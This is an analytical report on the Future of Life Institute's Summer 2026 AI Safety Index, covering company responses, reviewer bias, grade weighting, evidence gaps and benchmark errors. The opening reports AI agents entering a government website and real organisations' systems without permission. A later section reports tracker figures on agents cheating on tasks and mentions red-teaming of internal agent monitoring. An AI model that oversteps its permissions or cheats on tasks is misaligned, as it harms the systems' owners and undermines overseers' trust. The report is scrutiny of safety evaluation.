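In September Mensch called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". The remark was not about the Index. Constantin reports it alongside recent failures at closed developers. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission, and Anthropic had described three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and entered an organisation's real systems. Mistral's defenders could cite these failures as evidence that a developer can lose control of a model even when it keeps the weights private.

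Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the gathering of evidence for the Index, both cautioned against the view that it sorts companies by openness when they spoke to Krishan (2026) for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. DeepSeek, which is open, scored close to xAI, which is closed. Tegmark said the top three companies might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been at it longest, but he declined to speculate.

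### What the other companies have said

xAI's reported comment on the Index consists of three words. When Reuters asked it about the December 2025 edition, it replied "Legacy media lies". Kachwala (2025), in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, notes that this seemed to be an automated response, so it probably shouldn't count as a view of the Index at all. xAI had in fact answered the questionnaire for that edition. Neither AFP nor Axios reports a comment from xAI in July 2026 or a reason why it stopped answering.

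In December 2025, Meta was the only American company in the Future of Life Institute's Index that had not responded, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), which reports no reason from Meta. Meta didn't respond to Reuters either. But that same month, the Foundation Model Transparency Index published a report that Meta had written about its own model, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), so Meta was not refusing to deal with raters in general. It responded to the Future of Life Institute in 2026, but the coverage doesn't explain why.

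Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek gave Reuters no comment in 2025, and AFP and Axios reported none from them in 2026. Both companies publish open-weight models, but this coverage contains no evidence that they share Mistral's objection.

Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters about the 2025 edition either, even though it had answered the institute's questionnaire.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on the 2025 edition, but neither disputed its grade or the method in the remarks Reuters published. OpenAI told Reuters that it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research, and "rigorously" tests its models. A Google spokesperson told The Independent that the company's safety framework sets out specific protocols for severe risks. Both companies cited the kind of material that the reviewers had already graded.

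### Possible reasons for declining a questionnaire

None of the companies' reported comments gives a reason for declining to respond. A company might decline for several reasons, some of which have better evidence than others.

Trade secrecy is the best-documented objection. Google and Anthropic both cited commercial confidentiality to the Transparency Index team to explain why they withheld particular facts. A company with a few secrets to protect could still return the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire and decline only the questions that touch on them, much as Zhipu declined one about whistleblowing in 2025. The idea that secrecy has led any company to ignore the whole questionnaire is conjecture.

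The idea that companies decline because of legal exposure is also conjecture, though the risk is real. The Future of Life Institute publishes the answers in full, so a lawyer or regulator can later compare them with what the company did. The institute reports a growing number of lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' deaths, some of them against OpenAI and Google. A legal department might well prefer to say nothing about safety beyond what the law requires, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did answer.

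No company in this coverage has complained about the staff time involved, but answering the 35 questions takes considerable work. Few employees could answer them all alone, so someone would have to collect answers from several departments and get them approved for publication in time. This would burden a small company more than Google, especially one that, like Mistral, had never done it before.

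A company may also distrust the rater. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. A company that considers those concerns exaggerated might expect a poor grade whatever it wrote, and decide not to respond. Mensch's public hostility to the American safety debate is well documented, but his reported remarks are about competitors, not the institute. There are no comparable reported remarks from xAI, and Kachwala notes that its founder, Elon Musk, was an early supporter of the institute.

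## Whether the grades reflect the raters' own priorities

Anyone who grades companies on safety has to decide what counts as safety, and a group that campaigns about AI may decide differently from a company that sells it. A critic of the Index can therefore argue that a high grade partly measures how much a company agrees with the Future of Life Institute. Even scrupulous reviewers would favour like-minded companies if the institute asked questions on which those companies tend to do well.

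The institute campaigns openly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes it as an NGO "that campaigns against the dangers of AI". According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), the institute circulated a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt to AI training. In October 2025 it organised the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's own press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), also says that it launched the initiative.

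### Credit for signing the institute's petition

One of the Index's ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The definition given to reviewers describes it as an open letter backed by a broad coalition and does not name the organiser, although a later entry on Z.ai calls it "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

The institute therefore treats support for its own petition as evidence of good conduct. A company could test its models thoroughly, publish everything it found and still think a ban would be a mistake. The indicator also seems out of place under Information Sharing, since a signature reflects a company's politics more than its openness.

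The indicator probably had little effect on the grades. Of the nine companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed, and Z.ai got a D for Information Sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. Anthropic got a B+, though its leaders had not signed. If a reviewer counted all ten indicators equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of a company's overall score, and going from an F to an A on it would raise that score by about 0.07.

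But Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. With equal weights, a difference of 0.6 on this indicator, such as a C+ rather than a C-, would be enough to explain the gap. Zhang's signature may have put Z.ai in fifth place, but nobody outside the panel can find out because each reviewer decided how much the signature counted.

Another indicator, on transparency about extreme risks, assesses whether a company's leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often and how specifically they talk about it. This can catch a leader who privately expects a disaster and keeps quiet, but a leader who sincerely thinks the danger is small, and says so publicly, would also do badly. The evidence sheet quotes Arthur Mensch of Mistral calling such warnings "distraction tactics" and declaring "I don't believe in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people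 across most kinds of mental work). Mensch may be wrong, but he is open about his opinion. The indicator has lower construct validity as a measure of transparency because a company must both be candid and agree with the institute to do well on it.

### A sixth of the score for existential safety

The Existential Safety domain reflects the Future of Life Institute's priorities more than any other domain does. The institute says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, whereas the Index as a whole echoes principles in the European Union's code of practice and the G7's reporting process. The institute included the domain because it considers planning for existential risk a pressing need, and it cites researchers who agree.

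The domain also assumes a particular view of the future. Its main indicator is based on the premise that the companies aim to build AGI or superintelligence, which many of them expect to do within two to five years. The institute looks for a detailed plan to keep such a system under control, and none of the nine companies has published one that satisfied it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often talk about AGI, so the institute is criticizing them for lacking a plan for their own goal. If a company's chief executive dismisses that goal, the criticism depends on whether the institute's forecast is right.

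The institute can answer that a system doesn't become safer because its maker underestimates the risk. An engineer who thinks the flood forecasts are exaggerated still has to build a dam that can withstand a flood. This is a good reason to ask every company for a plan, but how much a missing plan should count depends on how likely one thinks the danger is, and the institute has set that weight at one sixth.

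### The institute's safeguards

The institute has taken several steps to keep its own opinions out of the grades. It publishes the evidence reviewers saw, with a definition of each indicator and a paragraph on why it matters, so that readers who find the petition irrelevant can disregard it. It leaves the grading to outside reviewers and gives them a written standard for each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" with strong independent review, while an F means there is no credible assessment.

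Publishing the evidence is the most useful of these, because it lets readers make this kind of criticism of the choice of indicators. The written standards constrain reviewers less than one might expect. Under Safety Frameworks, an F is for a company with no credible framework, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without publishing one.

The reviewers are independent of the companies, but the Future of Life Institute chose them. It says it looked for experts without conflicts of interest. It evidently does not count support for its campaigns as a conflict, since Hardin lists one reviewer, Stuart Russell, among the statement's signatories. David Krueger, also a reviewer, initiated another well-known statement, on the risk of extinction from AI. The panel includes no prominent sceptic to balance them. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

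A panel like this may well grade every company harshly, but that would not explain why one ranks above another, whereas favouritism towards companies that share the panel's fears would. Anthropic would be the most likely to benefit, because the evidence sheets describe its leaders as among the most consistent in warning about extreme risks. Yet some of the panel's sharpest criticism was of Anthropic. One reviewer wrote that its retreat from earlier promises had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also criticised its "questionable military engagements", and the institute reports that they explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, even though xAI and Mistral also seek defence partnerships. That uneven grading disadvantaged the company whose public warnings most resemble the panel's own.

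### Why nobody can check how far the reviewers agreed

In the Current Harms domain, reviewers have to weigh safety benchmark results against reports of harm to people. OpenAI has some of the best benchmark results of the nine companies, but it also faces lawsuits over users' deaths. The institute's instructions set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer might give OpenAI an A for the benchmarks and another might give it an F for the deaths, and both would be following the instructions.

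OpenAI's published grade for Current Harms is a C. Three reviewers who each gave it a C would produce an average of 2.0, and so would three who gave it an A, a C and an F. Readers therefore can't tell from the average whether the reviewers agreed. The institute also doesn't publish how many reviewers graded each domain, and it gives no measure of agreement like the Foundation Model Transparency Index's figure of 89 per cent between two scorers.

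In their published comments, the reviewers treated missing evidence in different ways, which could easily lead to different grades. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could withhold their names and still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain.

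### Recalculating the ranking with other weights

Readers can, however, test how the weighting of the domains affects the results. The table below converts each published letter back into points and recalculates the averages with some domains left out. The fourth column omits Existential Safety. The fifth also omits Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, which deal largely with severe dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

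| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Without Existential Safety | Without all three severe-risk domains | Current Harms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 0.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
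| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.0 |

The institute rounds scores down to letter grades, so every company's letter grade is worth less than its published score. This rounding puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai even before any domain is removed.

Removing Existential Safety changes nothing else in the order. The six lowest-ranked companies all got an F in that domain, so it could hardly separate them. The exact overall scores confirm this. A company's overall score times six is the total of its domain scores. Subtracting the range of scores that its Existential Safety grade allows, then dividing by five, gives a range for its average across the other five domains. Anthropic's is about 2.85 to 2.93, OpenAI's 2.40 to 2.48 and Google DeepMind's 2.15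 to 2.21. Only Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ranges overlap, so no other pair could have changed places.

The domain makes the industry look worse. Without it, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+. The institute stresses that no company scored above a C+ and concludes that even the best are far from adequate. No company would be held to a C+ maximum if the institute had left out this domain, which most clearly reflects its own concerns, but the companies would still rank in the same order.

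Leaving out all three severe-risk domains is a harder test, since it discards half of the Index. Alibaba Cloud then narrowly passes Meta, and DeepSeek passes xAI. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind remain well ahead of the rest. Meta and the two middle-ranked Chinese companies stay close together, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are still at the bottom.

On Current Harms alone, Meta ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and ties with DeepSeek, while xAI and Mistral share last place. Using only one category is an extreme choice of weights, and Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta only if Current Harms counted for about 39 per cent of the total, instead of 17. The comparison is also less reliable than the others because the evidence sheets have no benchmark results for Meta's newest model. Reviewers instead cited matters such as a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, so Meta's D-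 rests on different evidence from the two C-minuses above it.

The broad tiers are therefore much more reliable than the individual ranks. A reader can be fairly confident that the panel thought better of Google DeepMind than of Alibaba Cloud, but Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud is not evidence of a real difference, and xAI's lead over DeepSeek is only weak evidence of one.

Mistral's position is unusually stable because it has the lowest letter grade, or ties for it, in all six domains. On these grades, it would come last or joint last however the domains were weighted. If the institute's priorities are unfair to Mistral, the unfairness must come from the choice of indicators or the grading within domains.

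### How small differences change a letter

Because the institute rounds down, Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Rounding down is not improper, and many examinations do it, but here it affects several of the results people are most likely to quote.

If the institute had instead given each company the nearest letter, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail, with a score of 0.33, just short of the 0.35 needed to round up to a D-. The institute presents as a key finding that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, which it takes to show that inadequate safety is a global problem. Ordinary rounding would leave only the European failure, but the institute could still make its point from the low scores, which would be the same.

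Letter grades can be misleading about how a company's score changes over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.10, a C, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave it 2.31, just enough for a C+. OpenAI's score then fell to 2.28 in summer 2026, which returned it to a C even though it had kept most of its gain. Google DeepMind's score fell further over the same six months, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

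Very small changes could produce a fall of 0.03. If one of three reviewers gave a domain a B- instead of a B, the domain score would drop by 0.1 and the overall score by less than 0.02. Two such changes would have put OpenAI below a C+. Between the two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel, Robert Trager joined it, and the institute added two indicators. Any of these changes could have moved the score by 0.03 without OpenAI doing anything differently.

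Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but in winter 2025 only 0.07 separated those places, and all five companies from fourth to eighth were within 0.19 of one another. Meta's score did rise, from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI's fell much more, from 1.17 to 0.65, and a different rounding rule or one reviewer's change of mind is unlikely to explain that drop.

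### What happened with sustainability ratings

Investors have long faced a similar problem with the agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, which often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sorted the agencies' methods into a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three sources. Scope is which matters a rater considers, such as lobbying. Measurement is how it scores each matter, and weight is how much each counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 and weight for only 6.

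If safety ratings behave the same way, the ranking's stability under new weights is less impressive, because weights were never likely to matter much. The exact percentages come from another industry and may not carry over. Either way, removing a domain tests only weight and part of scope. It can't show how the ranking would change if the institute collected evidence on things it now ignores, such as the safety tools that open-weight developers give their customers, or whether a different panel reading the same sheets would have given the same grades.

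Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The Index's results are consistent with a halo effect, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades in all six domains. A simpler explanation would also fit the results. These companies may have the best grades because they have large safety teams and do most things better than their rivals. A researcher with the individual grades could check whether reviewers who were unusually generous to a company in one domain were also generous to it in others.

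More ratings will not necessarily settle the matter. Berg (2025), summarising *Aggregate Confusion*, contrasts ESG ratings with credit ratings, which can be checked against a single measurable outcome, whether the borrower repays. Safety raters have no such outcome to check their grades against, and nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to test them.

Even so, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) conclude that noisy ESG scores contain some useful information, especially about stock returns. They oppose making all the agencies use one standard, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. For AI, this supports having several raters with different priorities and seeing where they agree. Their agreement would mean more if each also collected its own evidence, which the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI do only in part.

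## Whether published evidence shows what companies do

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F for Risk Assessment in the Summer 2026 Index. Each company might not be testing its models for dangerous abilities, or might be testing them and publishing nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. An F in this domain means that a company has no credible assessment, but most of the evidence for that comes from the documents the company releases with its models.

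The institute cites company spending on protecting model weights as an example of something it cannot assess. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could run it without the developer's filters, so this protection is among the most important safety work a closed developer does. The Index leaves out this spending because companies rarely disclose it. The institute looks instead at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks, but a company could measure its model's hacking ability carefully and still keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. Some developers describe their protections, but outsiders can't tell from a description whether the protections work.

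The institute says it chose indicators for which it could identify meaningful differences between companies. That makes sense for a ranking, but it favours documented practices, and the institute accepts that it may undervalue things like safety culture. According to Cumming, when the institute announced the previous edition, it listed limited disclosure first among the causes of the gap between the leading companies and the rest.

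### Work that a company has not written up

The evidence sheet on dangerous capabilities has "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral under both biological and cybersecurity risk. Z.ai's entry for biological risk records that the company released the same version of its model that it had tested in its final safety evaluations, but gives no details of those evaluations. If the entry is accurate, Z.ai tests its models before release, but nobody outside the company knows how well it does so.

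Z.ai did publish one relevant result. Its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a public benchmark of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence sheet includes this score but describes it as unrelated to risk assessment, while it lists Anthropic's result on the same benchmark, for Opus 4.7, as part of that company's risk evaluation. The distinction is defensible, since Anthropic used the result to judge how dangerous its model was and Z.ai apparently used it to show how capable its model was. Still, Z.ai made the same measurement as Anthropic without describing it as safety work.

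The institute was more willing to assume that companies use watermarks without evidence from the companies themselves. It recorded "None found" for text watermarks at Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud it recorded a yes, on the grounds that a Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content and that the government enforces it. The three companies may well comply, but the sheet contains no check of whether they do.

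Good practice is more likely to go unseen when it is done on a small scale. Anthropic's biological tests of Opus 4.7 involved nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with scientists who had doctorates. A company working on that scale would have to recruit outside specialists and would probably want to reassure customers with the results. A few engineers running standard tests the week before a release might leave no public trace. Some modest testing could therefore lie behind the four Fs, but a programme like Anthropic's is less likely to.

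### Good documents and weak practice

Whistleblowing offers the clearest cases of the opposite error, in which a company's published policy looks better than its conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable in quality, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it and for suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. At Alibaba Cloud, the evidence included retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault.

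Reviewers could see these mismatches because the Index has a separate indicator for each company's record, which draws on press reports and past incidents. Most indicators have no such second source. Journalists also write far more about OpenAI than about Z.ai or Mistral, so a clean record at a less prominent company may partly reflect a lack of coverage. Government inspectors sometimes provide the missing evidence. In 2025, a Chinese cybersecurity centre found that Z.ai's chatbot app had collected more information than its users had authorised, which nobody could have learned from the app's privacy policy.

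The institute concludes that what Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public is "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet it bases a sixth of the overall score, the Safety Frameworks domain, on written commitments. Reviewers can mark down a visibly weak framework, as they did with xAI's, which has no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. They will find it much harder to detect when a company ignores a strong framework.

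Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only one of the nine to explain how its outside testing relates to its own use of a model, and it admitted that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute criticised the delay and recommended that OpenAI test earlier. Other companies may wait just as long or longer, but reviewers can't criticise them for delays they haven't disclosed.

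### Agreement with other ratings

Readers might take agreement among several ratings as evidence that a company's grade reflects what it does. SaferAI's ratings and the Index's Safety Frameworks grades both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Both also place Meta and Google DeepMind close together, but in opposite orders.

This agreement is weak evidence, because the Index borrowed SaferAI's indicators and consulted its evidence. (The companies have also revised their frameworks since SaferAI rated them, so the two sets of graders read different versions.) Even if the graders had worked independently, both groups would have been reading the companies' promises, so their agreement would not show whether the companies had kept those promises.

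The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which collected its own evidence, ranked OpenAI above Meta, Meta above Mistral, and Mistral above xAI. The AI Safety Index has the same order, except that it puts xAI above Mistral. But the Transparency Index measures only disclosure, so this agreement could mean either that more open companies are also safer or that the AI Safety Index mostly measures openness.

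The Index's reviewers appear to have responded to more than the amount disclosed. OpenAI and Meta are only four points apart on transparency, but the Index grades OpenAI almost a full grade higher. A better test would be a company that discloses nearly everything, such as IBM, the top scorer for transparency, but the Index doesn't grade it.

### Benchmark results for the nine companies

Anyone with access to a model can run a safety benchmark on it, whatever the developer has published. Benchmarks are therefore the Index's best evidence on whether a low grade reflects more than poor disclosure. The institute gives reviewers results from four sets:

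- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of harmful answers, social bias and excessive refusal.
- AIR-Bench, also run by Stanford, has 5,694 tests and measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies.
- TrustLLM covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard has six tests. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes them, they include how easily people can pressure a model into giving false answers and how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

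| Company | Model tested | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Meta | Muse Spark | None | None | None | None | D- |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
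| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Alibaba Cloud has the best result on HELM Safety and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench, although both got an F for Risk Assessment. Models don't learn to refuse harmful requests this reliably by accident, so both companies must have done a fair amount of safety training. Their grades for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks don't reflect that work.

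Those Fs may still be right, because Risk Assessment concerns much more specialised dangers. One test on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard uses expert questions about viruses, which a model should refuse to answer because the answers could help someone do serious harm. On a scale where 100 is worst, Alibaba Cloud's model scored 99.5 and Z.ai's 98.4. These scores fit the reviewers' impression that neither company has given much attention to such risks.

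But Google DeepMind's model also scored 99.5, and Google has published a detailed account of its biological testing. OpenAI scored 84.0. Only Anthropic (42.3) and xAI (43.9) scored well below that, and xAI got a D- for Risk Assessment. Google could reasonably reply that refusals were less urgent because its tests found the model was below the level at which it would give serious help with a weapon. But this means a company can assess a danger thoroughly and still release a model that behaves like one from a company with no published assessment.

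xAI shows how much benchmarks can miss. Its results are close to Google DeepMind's on the first three sets and clearly better on the fourth, yet it got an F for Current Harms while Google got a C. Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of children in large numbers and fake nude pictures of real people. None of the four sets measures how a company responds when its product is causing harm on that scale. The institute calls benchmark performance "a floor", and reviewers were right to look beyond it here.

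A company's test results can also improve while its grade falls. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gave the AIR-Bench scores that reviewers saw for the previous edition: 0.40 for xAI, 0.48 for DeepSeek and 0.55 for Z.ai. By summer 2026 the scores had risen to 0.77, 0.78 and 0.94, but all three companies had a lower overall grade. The higher scores and lower grades are compatible because Stanford had tested different models and the reviewers had new incidents and indicators to consider. A reader who saw only the falling grades would probably assume that these companies' models had become less safe, although on this test they had become much safer.

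High scores are also easier to get than they look. HELM Safety includes HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original test disguises each request with 16 methods of attack, but HELM puts it to the model directly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method on nine models of the time, and scores fell by about 26 per cent on average. It also warns that the benchmark can't establish that a model is safe, and that scores near the maximum no longer separate the best models. Alibaba Cloud's lead of 0.02 over Anthropic therefore means very little.

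Mistral is last on all four sets, usually by a wide margin. Its model dates from December 2025 and is older than some of its rivals. The tests also leave out any controls that customers add, and Mistral told Axios that customers are the ones who should add them. But the results don't depend on what Mistral has published or whether it answered a questionnaire, so they are the strongest reason to think that its low grade reflects more than missing information.

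### Google's zero on the bias test

The HELM Safety result on BBQ, a test of social bias, is misleading. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* explains that the test asks each question twice, once with too little information to answer it and once with enough. One question without enough information describes a Christian and a Muslim running away after a bomb has gone off and asks who probably planted it, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

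Kaiyom and colleagues say that a model's HELM Safety score is the average of its scores on all five tests. Mistral Large 3's published score of 0.67 is that average, including its 0.14 on the BBQ test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its published score of 0.87 is the average of only the other four tests.

The table below shows every company's average, recalculated both ways. The inputs are rounded, so a result can differ from the published one by 0.01.

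| Company | BBQ score | Published average | All five tests | Without BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| xAI | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

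Reviewers saw Google 0.20 ahead of Mistral. The lead shrinks to 0.03 if BBQ counts for both companies and to 0.07 if it counts for neither. Without BBQ, Mistral also passes Z.ai and is no longer last.

Neither low score is likely to measure bias. A model that always chose the stereotype would get every question wrong when the information was insufficient. When the information was sufficient, the stereotype would be the right answer about half the time, so the model would score roughly 0.25 overall. Guessing at random among three options would give about 0.33. A model would score zero only if it got every question wrong, even when the text supplied the answer.

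A fault in the test is more plausible. HELM accepts a BBQ answer only if it matches the expected one exactly, and it gives the model no worked example first. A model that reasons correctly but writes a sentence instead of the expected single letter could score zero. Earlier results also point to a fault. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), all six companies with results scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on BBQ, including 0.96 for Google, 0.97 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for xAI. These three companies' scores had dropped sharply by May 2026. In a separate set of tests in XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro came second overall. The report singles out an Alibaba model for a poor BBQ result, 45 per cent.

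Gemini may have returned empty answers. In the *Gemini API Empty Response Bug Report*, a user describes getting them from Gemini 3 Pro with its temperature, a setting for randomness, at zero, which is also the setting HELM uses for BBQ. The user suspected that the model had reached its output limit while reasoning, before it began to answer. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* lists a fix for empty answers on AIR-Bench and better handling of content that Gemini blocks, so HELM's developers have dealt with related problems before. None of this establishes what happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Index's evidence sheet contains no explanation.

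If the zero is a technical failure, leaving it out of Google's average was reasonable, but Mistral's 0.14 should have been left out too, because it is also too low to be a believable measure of bias. The scores may never be corrected, because Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* announced that HELM's leaderboards would take no new evaluations from 1 June 2026, the day after the institute collected its results. To cover new models in its next edition, the institute will need a new source for two of its four sets of benchmarks.

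The correction would not help Mistral much. Its HarmBench score was 0.47, the lowest of the eight models, and HELM uses other models to judge HarmBench answers, so an unexpected format is unlikely to explain the low score. Kaiyom and colleagues recorded 0.45 for an earlier Mistral model in 2024. Mistral Large 3 also came last of 14 models in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, an early 2026 ranking based on four component scores. Many models scored close to zero on one component, which may be another measurement fault. Without that component, Mistral would still be last, but DeepSeek's V3.2 would fall from fourth to eleventh.

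### Other errors in the evidence sheets

Some AIR-Bench averages are odd too. Google's published average is 0.77, which is impossible because its four component scores run from 0.81 to 0.85. Mistral's is 0.40, but its four components would average about 0.33 if weighted equally, as they were in the previous edition's sheet. This time the discrepancies lower Google's score and raise Mistral's, so the errors do not consistently favour the higher-ranked company.

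Alibaba Cloud's score of 56.3 on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard is an average of five tests, because the company has no result for the test in which attackers try to turn an agent against its instructions. Z.ai scored 75.8 on that test and DeepSeek scored 90.9. If Alibaba Cloud had scored between them, its average would be about 60 to 62, level with DeepSeek's or slightly worse.

The sheet also defines the virology score as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, but the heading above it marks lower scores as better. The Center for AI Safety describes the test as measuring how useful a model is at answering such questions, which fits the heading and not the definition. A reviewer who relied on the definition would have thought Mistral's score of 100 meant that it refused every hazardous question.

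Different sheets also describe different models. Reviewers read about xAI's own tests of Grok 4.1, its fine-tuning policy for Grok 4.2 and benchmark results for Grok 4.3. This may be unavoidable when a company releases models quickly, but reviewers can end up seeing a strong result for one version alongside a weak result for another.

These errors are very unlikely to have put Mistral last. If every reviewer had seen the corrected HELM average and raised Mistral from an F to a D- in Current Harms, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.45, still just below DeepSeek's 0.47. The sentence that calls OpenAI's grade a C+ instead of a C couldn't have affected anything either, because the score beside it is the same.

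Google DeepMind's grade is more fragile because its 2.01 is barely enough for a C. If three reviewers graded Current Harms and one of them, seeing 0.70 instead of 0.87, had given Google a C- rather than a C, its overall score would have dropped to about 1.99 and its grade to a C-. That would have been unfair if the zero was a technical fault. A correct AIR-Bench average might have put Google slightly further above the cutoff for a C.

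### How often the companies' agents cheat

Benchmarks made up mostly of single questions can't show how a model behaves when it works on its own. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9.

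Gray Swan ran these tests itself, so a company could not improve its result by publishing more. The order is close to that of the Index, where Anthropic is narrowly ahead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind is third and xAI is far behind. This is some evidence that the Index's broad tiers reflect real differences, but it isn't strong. With only four companies, two unrelated rankings would match this closely about one time in six, and the tested models are newer than anything the Index's reviewers considered.

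In the same tracker, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, more often than Grok. Google would therefore rank with the leaders if judged by Gemini 4 Neon but at the bottom if judged by Flash. The Index's benchmark tables include one model per company, so reviewers would not have seen a difference like this.

Tests of released models also can't assess a company's internal work, such as guarding model weights or supervising the agents its staff use. Reviewers with inside access have found gaps in such supervision, as METR did at OpenAI (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

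## What it means when a company does not answer

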